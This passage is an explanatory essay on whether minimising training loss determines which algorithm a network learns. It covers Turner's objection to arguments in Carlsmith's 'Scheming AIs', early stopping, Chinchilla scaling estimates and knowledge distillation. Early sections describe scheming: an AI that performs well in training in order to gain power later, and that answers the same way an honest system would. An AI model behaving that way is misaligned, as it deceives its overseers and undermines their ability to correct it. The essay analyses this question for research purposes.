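# Does minimising training loss constrain which algorithm a neural network learns? Evidence from early stopping and knowledge distillation

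## What does it mean to say that training minimises loss, and what is in dispute?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to those in a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs are, and people usually summarise the procedure by saying that training minimises loss.

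People who try to predict what future AI systems will be like often rely on the idea that training minimises loss. They cannot inspect a network that doesn't exist yet, so they ask which internal procedure would get the lowest loss and expect training to produce it. In November 2023 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, objected that loss does not constrain training that tightly. Understanding his objection requires a fairly exact idea of what loss is and how a training step changes it.

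### From one prediction to a loss

A language model reads some text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it puts out a score, called a logit. A fixed formula then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

The cross-entropy loss on that prediction, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

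Say the text so far is "She put the keys on the", and the model gives "table" a probability of 0.5, "shelf" 0.3 and "floor" 0.2. The next word turns out to be "shelf", so the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20 nats. The loss would have been 0.11 nats if the model had given "shelf" a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 nats at a probability of 0.01, so the loss is high when the model gives the actual next word a very low probability.

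The training loss is the average of this penalty over the examples the network trains on. In supervised training, the right answers are the labels or next tokens in the data. The held-out loss is the same average over new examples from the same source.

Even a perfect predictor has some loss on new text. Suppose "She put the keys on the" continues with "table" 50 per cent of the time, "shelf" 30 per cent and "floor" 20 per cent. Nobody who sees only those words can know which is coming, so the lowest possible average loss is 1.03 nats, reached by predicting exactly those probabilities. A network that predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead has an average loss of 1.26 nats. The difference of 0.23 nats is its excess loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest that any predictor could reach on that data.

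A network can memorise a fixed training set. If each passage occurs once in the set, with one continuation, a network that has stored them all can bring its training loss close to zero while its held-out loss stays high or gets worse. Much language-model pretraining avoids this because it is single-pass, meaning that the network trains on each example about once, so the loss on the next batch of text is nearly a held-out loss.

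### What a step of training does

A minimal example has one weight, w, and two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The network gives "yes" the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). At w = 0, p is 0.5, and if "yes" is the right answer the loss is 0.69 nats. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Here it equals p − 1, or −0.5, so the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill by the size of the slope times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, w rises to 0.5, p rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. A second step lowers the loss to 0.35. The first step reduces the loss by 0.22 nats, the second by 0.13, and each later step by less than the one before.

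Real networks can have billions of weights, and each step uses the average slope over a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Otherwise the procedure is the same. Each step calculates only the slope at the current weights, then moves the weights a short way. Nobody, and no part of the program, lists candidate algorithms and compares their losses.

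The lowest loss a network can reach depends partly on its capacity, meaning the set of functions that a network of its architecture and size can represent, whether or not training finds them. (Turner calls this "expressivity".) A small network cannot represent some functions, just as a straight line cannot follow a curve. The loss a network actually reaches also depends on training. Convergence is the point after which further training lowers the loss only negligibly. The loss at that point need not be the lowest the network can reach, because the loss can be nearly flat around weights that are far from the best ones.

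For the training loss, this gives four levels in a fixed order:

lowest loss for any predictor ≤ lowest loss within the network's capacity ≤ loss at convergence ≤ loss when training actually stops

"Training minimises loss" could mean that all of these gaps are small, or that one of them is. It could also mean only that the loss goes down, which nobody in the dispute doubts.

### Functions and algorithms

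A function, in the sense that matters here, is which outputs follow from which inputs. An algorithm is the internal steps that compute them.

Most people learn to add 47 and 38 by columns. They add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which gives 85. Starting at 47 and counting up by one 38 times also gives 85. The two methods give the same sum for every pair of whole numbers, so they compute the same function, but they are different algorithms. Adding two seven-digit numbers takes seven short steps by columns and can take millions by counting. Someone who has to stop after ten counts is left with 57, a kind of wrong answer that column addition would never produce.

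A third person has memorised a table of every sum up to 99 + 99. This person can answer 47 + 38 but not 250 + 313. The table therefore computes a different function from the other two methods, although all three people get full marks on a test drawn only from the table. Cross-entropy depends only on the output probabilities and the right answers, so it would be equal for all three on such a test.

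### The argument that Turner attacked

The dispute arose from *Scheming AIs*, in which Carlsmith (2023) asked whether an advanced AI might be a "schemer", performing well in training because this would help it gain power later. If developers used baseline methods to train a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than humans and knew it was in training, he put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25 per cent.

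Carlsmith's report uses training performance to argue both for and against the idea that training will produce schemers. He argued that once a model understands its own situation, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to improve its score. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how good performance serves its distant goal, and that reasoning might reduce its performance. Both considerations matter more if training strongly favours the best possible score.

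Carlsmith submitted the report on 14 November 2023 and announced it in a post, *New report*. By the evening of 15 November, Quintin Pope had posted a sceptical comment under it on the discussion forum LessWrong. Pope argued that each extra computation we suppose a network performs puts a further constraint on its weights. Networks that first form a hidden goal, and then work out that doing well in training would serve it, should therefore be rarer than networks that do the task directly. Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work on scheming Carlsmith had drawn on extensively, answered that working out how to do well in training is itself hard, and that scheming might be the easiest way to do it. Turner's comment is a reply to that remark.

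He wrote that he did not know why so many people think one can reason about training in the following way:

1. Judge in words whether some proposed algorithm gets a low loss. Turner's example is an algorithm that predicts text with many interwoven heuristics.
2. Think up, again in words, an algorithm that would get a lower one. His example is an algorithm that reasons out the whole situation on every forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) and works out what would minimise the loss on the next token.
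3. Conclude that SGD has an incentive to pick the second algorithm.

The loss-minimising argument is that if training minimises loss, enough training will replace heuristics with reasoning. This seems to follow because reasoning can predict text that heuristics get wrong. A predictor made of heuristics might use the rules that an opening bracket needs a closing one, that French words follow French words, and that a name from the start of a story is likely to come back. These rules often predict well, but they can fail, for example on the last page of a detective novel, just before the name of the murderer. A predictor that inferred the murderer's identity would give the right name a higher probability and so have a lower loss.

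The step matters for the debate about scheming because the algorithm in Turner's example reasons about its own training when it works out what would minimise its loss. Turner rejected the assumption that future models will need such a low loss that they will be "selected against" unless they try to do well or think about the training process. He later added a note that Hubinger does not think a model has to do this to survive training.

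### The objection and the evidence for it

Turner's central claim is that "loss just does not constrain training that tightly, or in that fashion". He grants only that, in a weak correlational sense, loss tends to fall during training and over the years of research. He offers early stopping and knowledge distillation as counterevidence to any stronger claim.

Early stopping means ending training while the training loss is still falling. Developers do it either because the held-out loss has begun to rise or because they can make better use of the remaining computing time, for instance by training a larger network.

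Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, often larger network, the teacher. For the text "She put the keys on the", the training data contain only the word that came next, while the teacher gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

Turner's only remark about early stopping was that people do it in practice to use compute effectively. This is a claim about the gap between the loss when training stops and the loss at convergence. If developers habitually stop while the loss is still falling, the networks people use are not at a minimum, and they may never learn an algorithm that would prevail only after longer training.

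Turner's claim about distillation is bolder. He wrote that, for a given level of expressivity, training on a larger teacher's logits will achieve substantially lower loss than supervised training to convergence from random starting weights. Suppose one copy of a small network learns from the data alone until its loss levels off, while another copy learns from a large teacher and ends up with a lower loss. Both copies can represent the same functions, so the weights that give the lower loss were also available to the first copy, but training did not find them. Turner inferred that training to convergence "isn't even well-described as 'minimizing loss'". The gap here is between the loss at convergence and the lowest loss the network is capable of, and training for longer would not close it.

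Turner did not specify which loss he meant. A student could beat its conventionally trained counterpart on held-out loss, on training loss, or on both. Lower training loss would show directly that ordinary training had missed a better solution to its own optimisation problem. Lower held-out loss could also result from the teacher keeping the student from memorising the training examples.

Turner also argued that theory was nowhere near precise enough to support confident reasoning about loss minimisation. The best results he knew of came from PAC-Bayes theory, a family of theorems that put an upper limit on the error rate of a trained network on new examples. As he recalled, they guaranteed an error of at most 2.7 per cent on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the measured error was 2 per cent. He called this a big achievement, but still too imprecise for that purpose.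 One might add that a limit on the error rate doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses to classify the digits. In a footnote, Turner also rejected the fallback position that the lowest-loss algorithm is at least a sensible worst case to prepare for.

The words "or in that fashion" suggest that the disagreement is about more than the size of any gap. When another participant protested that training obviously selects for low-loss algorithms, Turner asked what empirical content "selects for" was supposed to have. He described training as a local process in which each update reduces the loss along the steepest direction at the current weights and combines gradients from different subsets of the data.

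Elsewhere Turner has made the same complaint about reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. He wrote that people often imagine training first narrows the options to the policies with maximal reward, and other influences then break ties between them. His counterexample is a network that steered a mouse through mazes, with the cheese placed at random within the top-right five-by-five squares during training. Heading for the corner often misses the cheese, so if reward took strict priority, the trained mouse should always go to the cheese. In fact it did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, which were active in different situations and not all of which maximised reward. The example involves rewards in a small game, so it applies to the training of language models only by analogy.

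The thread did not settle the matter. Hubinger replied that training trades off loss against inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed the strength of the pressure separately, under the name "slack", in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*.

### Three links in the inference

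Getting from "this algorithm would have a lower loss" to "training will tend to produce this algorithm" takes several steps, which can fail independently. Two preliminary conditions are easy to overlook: the verbal estimate of the loss has to be right, and the better algorithm has to be within the network's capacity. Suppose both hold and, using invented figures, that the best predictor made of heuristics would average 2.10 nats, while the reasoner would average 2.05, the lowest loss the network can reach. Three more steps are still needed to conclude that training will tend to produce the reasoner.

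1. Training ends near the lowest loss that the network can reach. How near is near enough depends on the algorithms under comparison. If training ends at 2.06, it cannot have produced the heuristic predictor, whose best is 2.10. If it ends at 2.15, the loss rules out neither algorithm, and an advantage of 0.05 nats on paper settles nothing. Both early stopping and distillation, as Turner used them, are evidence against this link.

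2. Networks with equal loss behave alike. A loss of 2.06 nats is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and many different patterns of success and failure have the same average. One network might be better at dialogue and worse at computer code, and another the reverse. Behaviour also includes what a network does with inputs unlike any in its training data, on which the training loss is no measurement at all. The memorised table of sums had a perfect score and no answer to 250 + 313.

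3. Networks that behave alike run the same algorithm. Column addition and counting agree on every sum. If two networks can agree as completely as that and still differ inside, then even a full record of a network's outputs would leave its algorithm open. The debate about scheming depends heavily on this link, since a schemer and an honest system might give the same answers all through training, for different reasons.

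## How far above its lowest reachable loss does a network stop training?

Developers stop training early for two largely unrelated reasons. The older practice is to stop when the held-out loss rises. The other, which Turner had in mind, is to stop in order to save computing time for a better use. Both leave the training loss higher than it needs to be.

### Stopping when the held-out loss starts to rise

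Least squares is the problem of fitting a weighted sum of inputs to a set of answers by minimising the squared errors. It is simple enough that one can calculate exactly what an early stop leaves undone. The loss has the shape of a bowl. Along each axis of the bowl it equals ½·c·e², where e is the error (the distance still to go to the bottom) and c is the curvature. The slope is therefore c·e, and a gradient step of size s takes the error from e to e − s·c·e, which is (1 − s·c)·e. Every later step multiplies the error by the same factor, so

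error after t steps = (1 − s·c)^t × error at the start

With a step size of 0.5 and 1,000 steps, the factor along an axis with a curvature of 1 is 0.5^1,000, which is effectively zero. Along an axis with a curvature of 0.001, it is 0.9995^1,000, so about 61 per cent of the error remains. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 9,200 steps in total.

The training data determine the curvature. An axis is steep if the combination of inputs it represents varies a lot across the examples, and shallow if that combination hardly varies. Gradient descent therefore learns high-variance combinations faster than low-variance ones.

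The unfinished axis adds little to the loss. If both errors start at 1, the loss falls from 0.5005 to 0.0002 in 1,000 steps, a drop of more than 99.9 per cent, although one of the two weights has covered only 39 per cent of the distance to its optimum. That weight's remaining error would matter a great deal on new inputs in which the faint combination varied strongly.

Whether training to the lowest reachable loss improves held-out error depends on noise. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) derived the held-out error of early-stopped least squares when the examples far outnumber the weights. Each axis adds two terms to this error. One is the part of the real pattern that the weights have not learned yet, which shrinks with every step. The other is the noise they have picked up from the training examples, which grows with every step. The sum usually falls and then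 rises, and the best time to stop is when it is lowest.

Rohin Shah gave a small example of fitted noise in the Alignment Newsletter. The true rule is that the answer is the sum of two inputs, so the right weights are (1, 1). Both training examples have wrong answers. The inputs (−1, 3) are given the answer 3 instead of 2, and the inputs (0, 1) are given 0 instead of 1. Only the weights (−3, 0) fit both examples exactly. If gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, and new inputs have a variance of one, the average squared error on new inputs due to wrong weights is 2.00 before training, 1.62 after two steps and 1.93 after ten, and it rises to 17 as the training loss falls to zero.

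Early stopping therefore acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Regularisation usually means adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that the two are closely related. If gradient descent starts from zero with a small enough step size, the weights at every step exactly minimise the training loss plus a certain penalty. Relative to the curvature, this penalty is largest on the shallow axes, and it shrinks as training continues. In the example with 1,000 steps, the penalty is almost zero on the steep axis. On the shallow axis it is 0.0015 against a curvature of 0.001, enough to hold the weight at 39 per cent of its final value. Ali and colleagues also compared early stopping with ridge regression, which penalises the squares of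 all weights equally. With infinitely small steps and matching settings, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

An early-stopped linear model therefore minimises the loss plus the penalty, and one could try to save the loss-minimising argument by asking which algorithm minimises that sum. This is much harder for a deep network, because the curvature changes as the weights move, the exact formula no longer holds, and we can't tell from a verbal description of an algorithm how steep the path to it would be.

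### Double descent

Nakkiran and colleagues, whose work Shah summarised in the same newsletter, found that the held-out error of image classifiers can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. They called this pattern double descent and also found it as model size increased. Most of the results needed label noise, meaning that the researchers had randomly mislabelled some of the training images, typically 10 to 20 per cent. Without label noise, the peak between the two descents was small or absent.

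Shah's two-example problem explains why double descent occurs as model size grows. When there are as many weights as examples, only one setting of the weights fits the data exactly, and it has to absorb all the noise. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which limits the noise's effect. Shah pointed out that this does not explain why longer training should help.

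Heckel and Yilmaz attribute this double descent to different parts of a network learning at different speeds. Each part's contribution to the test error falls and then rises, and two such curves with their lowest points at different times can add up to a fall, a rise and another fall. They tested this on a five-layer network that classified small photographs, with 20 per cent of the labels randomised. The early layers learned faster than the last one. When Heckel and Yilmaz adjusted each layer's step size separately, the double descent disappeared and the best early-stopped network improved.

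Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that all networks that fit the training examples perfectly do equally well on them, so inductive bias must explain why some do better on new examples. He added that inductive bias also matters a lot after only a few training steps, because the data have not yet had much influence. A commenter, samsamoa, objected that double descent appears only when people train far longer than necessary, and that stopping at the best held-out result removes it. Hubinger accepted this but maintained that larger models still have better inductive biases.

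Shah doubted that any of it would apply to powerful AI systems, because he expected them to have too much data to fit perfectly. For single-pass pretraining he seems to be right, since the network never gets near zero loss. Double descent is good evidence that training loss leaves the choice open among networks that have memorised a noisy training set. It is weak evidence about language models. (Some small networks also switch to a different algorithm long after they have fitted their training data, an effect known as grokking.)

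### A student that beats its teacher by stopping early

Early stopping can make a network outperform the source of its labels. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong language models, such as GPT-4, on labels from weaker ones, such as GPT-2, and the strong models outperformed their teachers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that far simpler networks can also outperform their teachers.

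Each network has two layers, and training adjusts only the second, while the first keeps its random weights. The teacher has few units and is trained on the true answers until it reaches the lowest loss those units allow. The student has many more units but is trained only on the teacher's answers. It could reach a training loss of zero by copying the teacher perfectly, including its mistakes.

The student is better than the teacher before it gets that far, for the same reason that early stopping works in least squares. By time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of each component of the teacher's function, where λ corresponds to the curvature. The proof assumes that the true function has only components with a large λ. A teacher with few units cannot represent these without also producing some output in components with a small λ, all of which is error. A student that stops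 at the right time has learned nearly all of the teacher's large-λ components and very little of this error.

Medvedev and colleagues scaled the loss so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. In the best case, the student's loss is roughly the square of the teacher's. Their simulations with linear networks fit a curve on which a teacher loss of 0.08 corresponds to a student loss of about 0.007. They also proved that the student's loss cannot fall below three quarters of the square of the teacher's, so a nearly useless teacher cannot produce a good student. When the simulated students trained for too long, their advantage over their teachers shrank and eventually disappeared as each student became a copy of its teacher.

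The function with the lowest training loss is a copy of the teacher. A student would learn that function if it trained forever, but the student anyone would want to keep stops early and learns a different one. This result depends on the truth lying in the components that the student learns fast. If the truth had been in the slow components, stopping early would have kept the student from learning it.

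### Stopping because the compute has a better use

In single-pass pretraining, the held-out loss keeps falling, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. They have a fixed amount of computation to divide between the size of the network and the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that it was most efficient to train very large models on relatively little data and stop "significantly before convergence". For a tenfold increase in computation, it recommended 5.5 times as many parameters (weights) and only 1.8 times as many tokens.

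In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) agreed that large models should not be trained to their lowest possible loss, but thought developers were stopping much too soon. After more than 400 training runs, they recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which works best if it declines over the planned length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computation as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range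 of tasks.

They also fitted a formula for the final loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens of supervised training (distillation has a scaling law of its own):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, so the other two terms together are the excess loss. A/N^a is the amount by which a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of the ideal, and B/D^b is the extra loss from not training to convergence. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the runs from a published graph and re-estimated the coefficients:

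L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.081 nats and the third is 0.075, giving a total loss of 1.974. With unlimited data, the third term would vanish and the loss would be 1.899. Chinchilla therefore stopped about 0.075 nats above its infinite-data limit. This gap is 4 per cent of its loss and nearly half of its excess loss.

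The same formula gives Gopher a limit of 1.868, lower than Chinchilla's, but Gopher stopped 0.132 nats above it, at a loss of 2.000. Chinchilla reached a lower loss because it stopped closer to its own limit.

Chinchilla would have needed 6.7 times as many training tokens to halve the gap between its final loss and its lowest reachable loss, and about 540 times as many, or some 760 trillion, to cut the gap to a tenth.

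The figure of 0.075 is an extrapolation to infinity and could easily be off by a factor of two. The original coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues give 0.142. The two estimates differ because the program that fitted the original curve averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before it had converged. With unrounded coefficients, the errors of the two fits look similar on a plot, but the unfinished fit implies that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the finished one implies about 20.

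Later work supports the advice on dividing computation more firmly than it supports the exact formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice still holds under various perturbations of the analysis. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the simple sum with a formula in which model size and data interact. On one large collection of runs, this formula had less than half the simple sum's error in predicting runs that used more data than those in the fit. If model size and data do interact, the distance to the limit depends on model size as well as the number of tokens.

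Even a perfect estimate of the limit would not be an estimate of the lowest loss the network could achieve. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the second term as the shortfall of a perfectly trained network, but they estimated it from ordinary training runs. Ordinary training may always miss some better set of weights, and the formula has no separate term for the extra loss this would cause.

Networks so rarely converge that some researchers have given up on convergence as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* included a formula for when a model converges. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) argues against that formula, citing models of only 15 million parameters that had still not converged after 500 billion tokens. Training four times longer lowered the held-out loss by another 0.05. Researchers who report that they trained "until convergence" may also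 have stopped too soon without noticing. They often use a rule that ends a run after a set number of checks without improvement (the patience). In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022), several runs that stopped under such a rule had a higher loss than the trend from other model sizes predicted. Raising the patience lowered the loss considerably further, and it settled at the predicted value.

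### How long developers train now

Developers long ago stopped following Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers deliberately train them well past this ratio, a practice called overtraining. The table gives some examples, all but the last from a dataset kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

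| Model | Date | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 (400 per active parameter) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 16 (484 per active parameter) |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 14 trillion | 438 |
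| LFM2.5-350M | March 2026 | 28 trillion | 80,000 |

The last row comes from the announcement of Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, a model small enough to run on a phone. Its predecessor was trained on 10 trillion tokens.

By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens ends about 0.03 nats above its infinite-data limit, less than half of Chinchilla's distance. For LFM2.5-350M, the distance is 0.025 nats, while the term for model size is 0.51 nats. These figures are rough because the newer models use different training text and tokenizers, and the original runs stopped at about 500 billion tokens. But the difference between the small model's two figures is so large that it is probably real. A heavily overtrained small model has a loss close to its own limit but far above that of the best possible predictor. If the loss-minimising argument fails for such a model, early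 stopping is unlikely to be the main reason.

Time also limits how long the largest language models train. Epoch AI estimates that their training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. On the current trend, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027.

Text is also becoming scarce, and some developers respond by training on the same text several times. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this repetition helps, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They replaced D in the scaling law with an effective number of tokens, in which a repeated token counts for less than a fresh one. The benefit levels off: for a model of 600 million parameters that starts with 20 tokens per parameter, their coefficients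 imply that endless repetition is worth at most about four times the original text in fresh data. Larger models gain less. By their extrapolation, the common rule of thumb allowing four passes through the data is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter.

When the training data is repeated enough times, the older kind of early stopping comes back. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 150 million parameters for 100 passes through 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the number given by the Chinchilla ratio. The held-out loss reached its lowest point, 4.015 nats, on the 16th pass and then rose. Replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, was enough alone to lower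 the minimum to 3.841, reached on the 28th pass. The best combination of changes, which also had the model predict some passages backwards and some tokens further ahead, lowered it to 3.805.

The network and the original text were the same throughout, so the network could have had a loss on new text 0.21 nats lower than the best that ordinary training reached. That gap is nearly three times the estimate for Chinchilla, and more passes through the unaltered text would have widened it.

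### What a gap of this size leaves open

Training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and Chinchilla stopped about 0.1 nats above it. The reasoning predictor's hypothetical advantage of 0.05 nats over heuristics is smaller than that gap, so the loss alone could not show that training must have found the reasoning predictor.

A model that stops short of its minimum may still have been under strong pressure towards lower loss. An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.37 nats. Starting from there, Chinchilla would have covered about 99 per cent of the distance to its limit of 1.90 when it reached a loss of 1.97. That loss rules out the many algorithms whose best possible loss is higher, such as one that can only reach 2.5. Some pressure remained when training stopped, since by the formula another 1.4 trillion tokens would have lowered the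 loss by 0.017 nats.

How much this matters for a particular algorithm depends on how often the algorithm helps. Suppose that identifying the murderer in a detective novel improves the prediction by 5 nats, but on only one token in 100,000. The average loss then falls by 0.00005 nats, 1,500 times less than Chinchilla's gap. If the ability served no other purpose, it would be like a shallow axis in least squares, and training could well end before the network learned it. But the same machinery for keeping track of people and motives might also help a little with millions of ordinary sentences, in which case the network would learn it early. We can't tell from early stopping alone which case applies.

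## Why does a small network often do better when it learns from a larger one?

Turner expected a small network to reach a substantially lower loss when trained with a larger teacher than with labels or next tokens alone. Researchers have run similar comparisons for more than a decade, mostly with image and speech classifiers. They usually measured the error rate on new examples, which is related to held-out loss but not identical to it.

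### The distillation loss

Suppose a network has to classify a photograph of a dog as dog, wolf or bus. The label gives dog a probability of 1 and the other classes 0. A trained teacher might have logits of 5, 3 and −2, which give the probabilities in the table. The student currently gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the target, and a training step moves the logit in the opposite direction to the slope.

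| | Dog | Wolf | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
| Student | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slope with the label as target | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slope with the teacher as target | −0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Training on the label pushes the scores for wolf and bus down equally hard, whereas training on the teacher's probabilities pushes bus down more than twice as hard as wolf, because those probabilities reflect that this dog looks a bit like a wolf.

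When a teacher is almost always right, this information sits in very small numbers. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. Such tiny probabilities barely affect the cross-entropy, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their solution was to divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

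p(class i) = exp(z_i/T) / (sum of exp(z_j/T) over all classes j)

At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 just over a third as much. For the dog, a temperature of 4 changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10. The student uses the same temperature during training and goes back to 1 afterwards. The full distillation loss is a weighted average:

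loss = (1 − α) × (cross-entropy with the label) + α × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher, both at temperature T)

Raising the temperature shrinks the slopes from the teacher's part by a factor of about T², and multiplying that part by T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the teacher. Many later researchers replace the cross-entropy in the teacher's part with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This subtracts a constant, which makes the value zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and leaves the slopes unchanged.

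If α is 1, the labels drop out of the loss, which is then lowest when the student copies the teacher perfectly. A student can therefore predict the labels better than the same network trained conventionally, even though the student's training never used them.

### Shallow networks and deep teachers

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained networks with a single hidden layer on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. A network with 8,000 hidden units and about 12 million weights, trained on the labels, misidentified 23.1 per cent of the speech sounds from speakers outside its training data. They then trained another single-layer network with about as many weights to match the averaged logits of nine deep convolutional networks, using squared error, which is nearly equivalent to the distillation loss at high temperatures. The error fell to 21.6 per cent, slightly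 below the 21.9 per cent of a network with three hidden layers trained on the labels. With 400,000 hidden units, training on the averaged logits instead of the labels lowered the error from 23.6 to 20.0 per cent.

The shallow students learned from the same 1.1 million snippets of speech as the networks trained on labels, but with the labels removed. Ba and Caruana concluded that shallow networks are limited mainly by how people train them, and that a better learning algorithm should be able to find the more accurate function from the original data.

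This is close to Turner's claim, but the measure is test error. Ba and Caruana also reported that shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they had learned the accurate function. They described the teacher's effect as a kind of regularisation and thought better regularisation might close some of the gap. If they are right, the network trained only on labels did not necessarily have a higher training loss than the student.

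Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show a larger improvement. The test error of a mostly shallow network fell from 21.8 per cent with labels to 15.1 per cent with one deep teacher and 14.2 per cent with an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged). These results are harder to interpret because the students also had a million additional unlabelled images, twenty times as many as the labelled set. A follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), found that the method works less well on CIFAR-10 than on speech, and concluded that accurate image classifiers need several convolutional layers even with a very accurate teacher. Distillation helps a network use its capacity better, but there are still functions the network cannot learn.

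### Thousands of passes through the same photographs

A student may need far more training than usual. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as the student. The teacher was a much larger network of the same family that takes about ten times as much computation to run. They trained the student on the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy on held-out photographs, in per cent; the teacher's was 83.0.

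| Passes through the training set | 90 | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (best set-up tried) | 76.59 | 78.08 | 78.15 | 76.59 | – |
| Teacher's probabilities, fixed for each photograph | 76.45 | 77.76 | 78.11 | 77.56 | 76.95 |
| Teacher's probabilities, recalculated for each altered photograph | 78.00 | 80.30 | 81.54 | 82.18 | 82.31 |

Trained on labels, the network peaked at about 1,200 passes and then got worse. The student in the bottom row was still improving after 9,600 passes, when it was 0.7 points behind its teacher. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, a student caught up with its teacher after 30,000 passes, reaching 91.06 per cent against the teacher's 91.03. The best network trained from scratch on the pet labels reached 74.24 per cent.

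The middle row is the most informative. There, the student had a teacher's probabilities and still did no better than with labels, so softer targets alone were not enough in this experiment. The two teacher rows differ in how Beyer and colleagues altered the photographs. For the bottom row, they cropped each photograph at random, blended pairs of photographs, and ran the teacher on the same picture the student received. If a crop cuts the dog out of a photograph, the label "dog" can be wrong, but the teacher's output changes with the crop. The student therefore had a practically unlimited supply of new pictures with suitable targets.

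On a small set of flower photographs, the students with fixed targets reached a much lower distillation loss on the training photographs than the other students, but did worse on new photographs.

The teacher had also trained on more data, because it had learned from a larger collection, ImageNet-21k, before Beyer and colleagues used it. This doesn't explain the student's success on ImageNet, since a ResNet-50 that had trained on the larger collection reached only 78.4 per cent. It might explain the student's success on the flowers, where a ResNet-50 with this prior training reached 97.50 per cent using labels, more than the student's 96.93 per cent after a million passes.

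### Language models

Language model researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 12.2 corresponds to a loss of 2.50 nats.

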